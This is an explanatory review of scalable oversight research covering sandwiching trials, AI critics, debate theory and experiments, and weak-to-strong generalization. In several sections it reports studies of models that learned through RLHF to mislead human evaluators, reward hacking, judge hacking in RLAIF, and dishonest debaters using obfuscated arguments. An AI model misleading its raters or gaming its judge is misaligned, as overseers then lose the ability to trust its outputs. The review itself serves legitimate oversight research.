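# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong research: what came from AI labs, what came from outside, and what restriction would cost

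## What problem does this research address, and how can it be tested today?

Scalable oversight refers both to the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided and to methods for doing so. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The problem arises because developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their outputs, and those outputs now include long programs, proofs and research reports that few people can check in the time they have. Nearly all the evidence on possible solutions comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab (a company that builds the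 most capable models) using a scalable oversight method in production.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard to perform but easy to judge. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after hearing it explained. The paper's example is a move in the board game Go chosen by AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Only a player of roughly AlphaZero's strength can tell whether the move is good.

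### What goes wrong when the supervisor cannot tell

A standard way to steer language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The procedure works very well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but no step tests whether the raters can do this.

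Raters may mark down correct answers that they cannot follow, which, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, could limit a model's use of its knowledge. They may also approve wrong answers that look right. This error is more dangerous because training pushes the model toward whatever answers raters approve. Raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given is called reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimizing heavily against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered performance as measured by a better one.

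Reward hacking can fool people as well as reward models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the programs, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. For the questions, where the reward model was built from human judgements of the same kind of task, the error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

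These evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and reviewers with more time would presumably catch more errors. A program received its reward for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for human evaluation. This substitute agreed with the human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

Developers can replace the human rater with an AI judge, a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This is cheaper, but the AI judge also makes errors that a model can learn to exploit, which is called judge hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect developers to use each generation of model to judge the next, which would make the judge weaker than the model it judges. Judge hacking occurred in their baseline run, where a Gemini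 model trained on the verdicts of a smaller Gemini model earned more and more reward while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell. Using a different judge may not help much, because the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites evidence that answers that fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families.

### Building a knowledge gap on purpose

To study the problem today, an experimenter needs a supervisor who knows less than the system and an independent way to grade the results. Researchers have found several ways to set up such experiments.

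Sandwiching tests oversight with people. In Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the model is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group has to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts. Bowman and colleagues give the example of laypeople trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or opening a textbook. The laypeople keep trying until they are convinced they have succeeded, and only then do clinicians assess the result. The experiment measures whether the laypeople's confidence was justified.

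In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. They used answer keys to multiple-choice questions instead of experts, and in one of the two tasks they made participants non-experts by giving them five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

In debate, two AI debaters, or a proposer and a critic, argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The simplest way to create this gap is to withhold information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a science-fiction story but showed the judge only their arguments, with a tool that marked which quotations came from the text. Language-model judges scored 48% with neither the story nor the arguments and 92.5% with the whole story, so the usefulness of debate could be measured by how far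 it raised scores within that range.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that a judge who merely lacks a document doesn't fully represent future oversight, because superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They therefore added tasks in which the judge is a weaker model but sees the same question as the stronger ones. The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues also involves a gap in ability. Its judge could solve about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems itself, and the model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

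Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) treat consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which feedback cannot separate right answers from wrong, and concede that it is probably an easy baseline to beat.

Weak-to-strong experiments need no human participants. Burns and colleagues train a small model on correct labels and have it label fresh examples, then train a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the large model simply copied its teacher, it would be no more accurate than the labels. When it turns out more accurate, the researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization, and their explanation is that the labels drew out something the large model already knew. The small model is the weak supervisor and the large one is the strong student.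 A second copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, gives the strong ceiling. From the accuracies of the three comes the usual score, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The student gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, and 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

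PGR is a ratio, so it does not show how large the gap is. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79.5% and a ceiling at 80% also give a PGR of 0.75, though the student is only 1.5 points better than the supervisor. Studies can also use different baselines. For debate training, Kenton and colleagues (2026) report a PGR that uses an RLAIF baseline in place of the weak supervisor, so their figure is not comparable with one from a weak-to-strong experiment.

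### Why the tasks have known answers

All of these designs require someone to mark answers as right or wrong. Sandwiching needs experts or an answer key, judge accuracy in a debate means agreement with the right answer, and every number in the PGR formula is a score against correct labels. Without these, researchers could measure only approval, which rose in the experiment by Wen and colleagues while correctness stayed the same.

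If correct answers existed for a real task, a developer would train on them directly and have no use for a fallible judge, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) observe. Researchers therefore run their tests on tasks that do not need scalable oversight, hiding the answers from the training process and using them for scoring. The hiding is imperfect, since Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels many times while refining them. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

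Some methods reduce the need for an answer key. Khan and colleagues rate debaters by how often they win, which requires no key, but they needed one to show that more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy by combining a small number of ordinary labels with judgments from experts who can only rule answers out. Both approaches still require someone to have reliable knowledge about the questions.

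Most of what remains untested is work without agreed answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. The worst cases for oversight are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because no amount of feedback then reveals the error. Multiple-choice exams and competition mathematics are at the crisp end. The tasks that Kenton and colleagues (2026) have in mind for debate include open-ended research, summaries of long documents and trade-offs between values, which are fuzzier.

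Bowkis and colleagues also raise a problem that does not show up in single questions. A safety assessment combines many findings, and if copies of one model produced them all, the findings may share the same mistake. They argue that debate and related methods do not yet have a good way to weigh such correlated evidence.

Burns and colleagues describe two gaps between weak-to-strong experiments and the supervision of future models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's errors. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of human text about the test tasks, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Both differences would make present results look too good.

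These tests are still useful, because a method that fails when researchers know the answers is a poor candidate for tasks where they don't. Success is harder to interpret, because nobody can confirm that the method also works on those tasks.

### What a project can release

Whether another group can check or build on such an experiment depends on what its authors make available.

| Release | What it lets another group do |
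|---|---|
| Paper | Examine the reasoning and rebuild the experiment from its description |
| Prompts | Give other models the same instructions, such as a debater's role and rules |
| Code | Rerun the procedure, or change one part and keep the rest |
| Data | Test a new method on the same questions and look for faulty labels |
| Weights | Run, inspect and retrain the model on their own machines |
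| Fine-tuning access | Train a developer's closed model on new labels without holding its weights |
| Log-probabilities | Read how likely the model finds each possible next word, without sampling many answers to estimate it |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and for many purposes it makes the last two rows unnecessary. But *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that answering questions about the effect of training data often requires the data itself or copies of the model saved partway through training. One such question is whether a model had already read about its test tasks.

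Outsiders studying closed models depend on the access the developer offers. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial services return log-probabilities for only the few most likely words, and others return none. Debate research can depend on these values; Khan and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4-Turbo's log-probabilities to pick the most persuasive of several candidate arguments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to sending inputs and reading outputs, at the developer's discretion, though developers have at times given selected evaluators more, including fine-tuning, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) warns that companies often withdraw older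 models, after which outsiders can no longer repeat an experiment on the same system.

The studies above differ considerably in how easily outsiders can repeat them. Wen and colleagues published their code and started from open-weight models, so another group could repeat the training and would mainly need to hire new evaluators. Kenton and colleagues (2026) used a proprietary problem set and training algorithm, so outsiders can build something similar from the paper but cannot rerun the experiment.

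### Who did the work

From here on, "lab work" means work whose authors are all employees of a frontier AI developer. Both studies by Kenton and colleagues are lab work, since everyone involved worked at Google DeepMind. "Outside work" has no such author, as with the work of Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. "Mixed work" has both kinds of author, or comes from a fellowship that a lab runs. The study by Khan and colleagues is mixed, since it included people from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller organisations.

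The boundaries are rough. Bowman and colleagues were nearly all at Anthropic, but three worked at the data-labelling company Surge AI and one was an independent researcher. Under a strict reading of the definition, their paper is mixed work, though most people would readily call it an Anthropic project. Author lists also don't show who paid for the computing or who had the idea.

How later groups use a result matters as much as who published it first. Replication tests a published claim again, for example by running the weak-to-strong procedure on a different family of models and computing the same PGR. Extension changes the method, setting or explanation, for example by replacing the small model's labels with labels from people. If the original code or model hasn't been released, it is hard to tell whether a replication failed because the claim was false or because a detail was undocumented.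 An extension can sometimes start from the idea alone.

Cotra wrote in 2021 that this kind of work had only just become possible, and mostly only inside industry labs. Papers, code and open-weight models have since let people outside the labs contribute. How much of the progress came from those people, and what would the field lose if labs restricted their papers, code, data or models?

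## Can non-experts with a model's help match experts?

Sandwiching came from outside the labs. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her medical example was about models such as GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had learned from a great deal of medical writing but tended to answer health questions the way a random internet user would. No part of the training could use clinicians' knowledge, because a method that relied on it would be useless where no experts exist.

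Cotra expected success to carry over to stronger models. If the same kind of help let weaker groups match stronger ones in several subjects and at several levels of human skill, she saw no particular reason for it to fail once a model passed the best humans. A commenter under her post replied that people have faced this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law works with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter expected their contract to be worse than one from an owner who also knows the law.

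### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic ran the first test in 2022. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, gave them a chat assistant, and warned them that it made mistakes. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could question it however they liked and could reset the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer twice. Five of them worked on MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, the reading task with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

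| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat the model's best solo result by about 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY. They did not match the experts, even when the researchers pooled their answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The expert figures are rough. MMLU's creators guessed what a committee of specialists would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

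The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, but was right on only 81% of them. This is a serious shortfall for a sandwiching experiment, since the laypeople are supposed to know when they have succeeded.

Participants wrote in their notes that on MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the assistant between questions. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for that quotation.

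Bowman and colleagues claimed that existing models and public question sets are good enough to run such experiments, though their own assistant was an unpublished Anthropic model. They did not claim that chatting with a model would be good enough to oversee more capable systems. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would see, although accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. They also dropped one of the five people on each task for scoring too well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), and acknowledged that this makes it harder to notice cases where help does nothing. They did not retrain the model, which Cotra's plan would have allowed.

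### Models that write criticism

A few months earlier, OpenAI researchers had tried a narrower kind of help than a general assistant. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Paid labellers then read a summary of some aspect of a text and listed every flaw they found. Half worked alone, and half saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

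Labellers who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In summaries written by the model, they found something wrong 78% of the time, against 54% for labellers working alone. These figures could be misleading, because a labeller who sees eight criticisms may accept some that are wrong. The deliberately flawed summaries provided a check, because their writers knew which flaws they had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, and the writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%).

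The assistance helped people find more flaws, but these were mostly minor, and people still missed more than half of the hidden ones. Saunders and colleagues also found that their models' yes-or-no judgements of an answer contained information that their written criticisms left out, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. The researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, released tens of thousands of human-written criticisms and related judgements. They also released the records of the assistance experiment, including the misleading summaries and their hidden flaws.

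OpenAI returned to the idea two years later with a much stronger model and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

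For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote reviews, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than they did. Raters who did not know who had written each review preferred the model's more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of mistakes in ChatGPT training examples that earlier raters had marked as flawless.

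CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors who started from its review caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered what the model had found. Filtering is useful, but it depends on people recognising false reports, and the experiment doesn't guarantee that they could do so on code far beyond their skill.

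The human baseline was weaker than the contractors' experience suggests. McAleese and colleagues found that the largest factor in the contractors' poor performance was that they wrote shorter reviews, which mattered more than any lack of knowledge. Part of the critic's advantage was therefore thoroughness. They worked at OpenAI, using a model from the GPT-4 family and examples from the pipeline that trained ChatGPT, so an outside group copying the procedure would have to start from a different model.

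Far more capable models have since replaced the ones both studies tested. The designs are now more useful than the scores, especially the method of planting a known error and counting how often people find it.

### When people did worse than the model

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter most. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF led models to make convincing mistakes without any instruction to mislead. According to their study, a method's success at catching deliberately built-in deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch this unintended kind. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on ChatGPT's own errors than on planted ones, which fits that warning, though ChatGPT's own errors were also easier for people to spot. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had no critic to help them, so it does not show whether help would have worked. The study had authors from several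 universities and from Anthropic.

A more direct challenge to assistance came from outside the labs, in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments funded by Open Philanthropy. Its authors came from Princeton, Georgia Tech and small research organisations, including the lead author's, Modulo Research. They suspected that Bowman's participants had done well partly because they already knew many of the answers, so they chose topics that most people know nothing about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language.

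In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI chat model. The researchers arranged the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. They also gave participants the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, below the 75% that participants would have scored by copying the model's answers.

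Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%. The other half scored 69%, clearly below the model, though the two groups did not differ reliably from each other. The arguments seemed to help specifically where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

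The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at hiding what it knows.

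For the second experiment they gave people more time, more pay and internet access. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a participant read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half of the participants also got a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

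The suggestions made no difference. The group that had them scored 73% and the group without them 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful to a non-expert, so the experiment tested rather poor help. An additional group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

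After 20 minutes of research, participants trusted GPT-4's answer more than before, even when it was wrong, though their trust rose less when it was wrong. The effect persisted in the second wave of the study, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some claim in GPT-4's explanation and took it as support for the conclusion. That is plausible, but people may also have found the same misleading evidence whichever answer they had seen first. The experiment does not separate these explanations, because only the ten extra participants researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer, and the researchers had neither assigned them at random nor planned for them in advance.

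### Where the gain in the first trial came from

Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversation records from Bowman and colleagues, along with data from a repeat of the experiment. In both datasets, participants talked to the assistant less on the MMLU questions they answered correctly. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns for correct answers and 5.6 for wrong ones in the original data, and 3.6 and 5.8 in the repeat. Long cross-examination therefore looks less important than the participants' notes suggest. Recchia and colleagues propose that participants would get much of the gain from a simpler strategy of answering the questions they know and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

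The pattern in the conversations is weak evidence by itself, since people presumably also talk longer about harder questions. A rough calculation gives the idea more support. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, which is what the MMLU participants scored alone. If that person copied the model instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of the questions they didn't know, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75.5%. The participants scored 75.4% with the assistant.

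The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, and there the participants did better, at 76.8%. They had the story and could check quotations against it, which may explain the difference. The calculation also assumes that the questions people couldn't answer were no harder than average for the model. If they were harder, copying the model's answers would have produced a lower score, and more of the participants' accuracy came from their questioning.

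In Recchia's first experiment, people knew perhaps 10% of the answers. They would have scored about 78% by following the strategy, but they scored 71%, so they must often have overruled the model when they should have accepted its answer.

This bears on Cotra's hope that a method that works in a sandwiching experiment will keep working once models surpass the experts. If the gain comes from facts that people know and the model doesn't, it will shrink as models learn those facts. It is more likely to last if it comes from people checking the model's claims against something they can read for themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI, and their results, which Recchia and colleagues cite, fit the more pessimistic possibility that the gain will shrink. Teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the human was stronger, but worse than the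 AI alone when the AI was stronger.

Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare any oversight method with simply having people read the model's own answer and explanation. As of 2025, they knew of no published study in which a method helped human judges beat this baseline on answers from a modern frontier model. Experiments in which debate helped human judges had compared it with consultancy, which is easier to beat.

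### Why exact repeats are rare

Among these studies, the second set of MMLU and QuALITY data comes closest to an exact repeat, and it came from the original team. Outsiders have mostly built new experiments around the same question rather than repeating earlier ones. The usual explanations are that participants are expensive, companies retire models, and tasks become too easy. Each explanation fits at least one of the studies above, though not always in the expected form.

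Cost depends heavily on the design. Recchia's freelancers earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for the full set, so the basic pay for 106 people came to about $89,000 before bonuses. The first experiment paid 192 people £18.16 each, about £3,500 in total, but got only four answers from each. Some of the freelancers dropped out, and at least one passed the work to somebody else. The researchers also changed the instructions and incentives partway through, so anyone repeating the study would have to choose which version to copy. With the suggested questions, people did significantly worse in the first wave, but not in the second.

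Recchia's experiments used dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are available only on OpenAI's terms, so nobody could repeat them exactly if OpenAI retired those models. Outsiders already can't repeat Bowman's exactly, because they never had access to the model. They could reuse the questions and instructions with another assistant, but any difference in the results might be due to the new assistant.

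A sandwiching experiment also needs a model that performs better than the non-experts but worse than the experts. Anthropic's assistant scored 57% on MMLU when asked directly, well below the 90% estimated for experts. A model that scored 90% or more would already match the experts, and participants would do best to copy its answers. Even with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues had to try questions from various fields before settling on four in which the model was right about 75% of the time. Non-experts can also outscore the model without any help, as two of Bowman's ten did.

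## Do debates between AIs help human judges find the truth?

A participant in a sandwiching experiment has to catch the assistant's mistakes alone. Debate gives part of that job to a second model, which wins by exposing the first one's errors. Irving and colleagues proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Since then, universities and mixed teams have run the main experiments with human judges, with results ranging from no benefit to large gains.

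### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

In the simplest version of debate, two copies of a model each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so training pushes each copy toward whatever wins. After training, a developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

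The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues wrote that experiments would have to settle whether the claim holds for each kind of task.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements would have missed something important. But the judge doesn't need to hear about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both sides always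 choose their strongest reply, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and learn which is probably the better player.

Irving and colleagues made this more precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. Working alone, H can answer only questions in the class P. If a model can propose a solution x for H to check, the pair can answer questions of the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) accept?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can then object with any y, the question becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right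 answer on every problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and mathematicians believe it is far larger than NP.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number is left, which takes 100 steps for a range of 2^100 numbers. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that number is prime.

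The 2018 paper calls these results analogies, since no real model can solve everything in PSPACE and people are not programs. In its one experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. Debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. Irving and colleagues considered this restriction essential, because a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can ever see the coin.

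### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always knows. A real opponent might be sure that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

A dishonest debater can take advantage of this by building an argument from many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, without needing to know which one. The honest debater can say that the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge where the mistake is. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because many true conclusions also depend on long chains of reasoning in which nobody can point to an error. This is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it undermines the central claim made in 2018, because lying is easy and refuting the lie may be impossible in practice.

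The theoretical reply has come in two stages. The first, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), limited the debaters' computing time as well as the judge's. For the problems its protocols cover, the debater arguing for the right answer has the higher expected payoff even when restricted to strategies that fit within the limit. This helps when the honest side has time to work through the whole computation, but not when a liar divides the question into parts that neither side can solve.

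The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and does not have to name the false one. The prover must then contest one of the probabilities, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win such a debate with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, under certain stability assumptions, which roughly require that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. It is unknown whether the arguments in a real research report would satisfy these assumptions.

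A small group of researchers developed this theory. Irving had left OpenAI and by 2025 was working at the UK's AI Security Institute. Brown-Cohen also worked on both Google DeepMind debate studies that Kenton led.

### Two experiments with no benefit

Experiments with people began with much simpler debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University (NYU) and Stony Brook University used human writers as debaters, partly to build a dataset for training models. Fourteen freelancers read stories from a draft of QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. For each question, they wrote an argument of at most 500 characters for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and chose up to three supporting quotations.

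The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. In each round they had the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, or the story with quotations and arguments. On about half the questions, both hurried and careful readers had earlier found the wrong option tempting. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. On the remaining questions, accuracy was also highest with quotations but no arguments, and lowest with the story alone.

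Parrish and colleagues suspected that one turn of argument was too short. The writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's argument. Some judges also distrusted and ignored the arguments, as nearly a quarter of 91 workers reported in a follow-up survey.

In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to rebut the original arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 candidates, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time without them, a difference that could easily be chance. They then changed the payments so that abstaining paid best unless a judge was at least 75% sure, and the arguments still made no reliable difference.

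### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) at NYU went further and did not let judges read the story at all. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, as both debaters and judges. They used only QuALITY questions that most hurried readers had got wrong and that nobody could settle from a sentence or two. Because the stories were fiction, judges had almost nothing to rely on except the debate, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability of 45% to 55%.

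In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software certified as genuine. One round could therefore reveal about 1.8% of a typical story. The judge could question both sides and end the debate at any point. To discourage endless debates, the researchers ranked judges by this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising p from 70% to 80% adds 0.19 points, which is more than the penalty for three extra rounds but less than the penalty for four. The logarithm makes it best for judges to report their true beliefs, because a judge who puts nearly all the probability on the wrong answer loses heavily.

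Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a format they invented in which the judge hears from a single adviser. The adviser could write twice as much in each turn as a debater. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text.

Michael and colleagues inferred from the judges' mistakes that debate's advantage over consultancy should grow as models become better at arguing. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater would have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a better adviser would presumably do more often.

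When GPT-4 replaced the humans as debater and consultant, the advantage disappeared. The researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at argument or deception, or that they had not prompted it well enough. The human comparison also had weaknesses. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

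Khan and colleagues soon showed that AI debaters could produce the same advantage. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, not by accuracy. Debates had three rounds and at most 900 words. Judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

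Michael and colleagues found the same ten-point gap between debate and consultancy with human debaters. The gap may have appeared with AI debaters this time because Khan used a stronger model and selected for persuasiveness, although the judges and the format were also different.

The same study tested the 2018 claim more directly, with a model as judge. Debaters won more often when the researchers assigned them the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Telling the truth was therefore easier than lying, at least on questions that verified quotations could help settle. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

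### Judges who already have an opinion

Supervisors of real AI systems will often have opinions about the question they are judging, whereas few people hold strong views about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. A dishonest debater could appeal to the supervisors' opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The team was mostly academic but included researchers from Google and Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

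Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave an initial answer, then spent three rounds questioning either two debaters or one consultant, all played by GPT-4o, which had sources to cite. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

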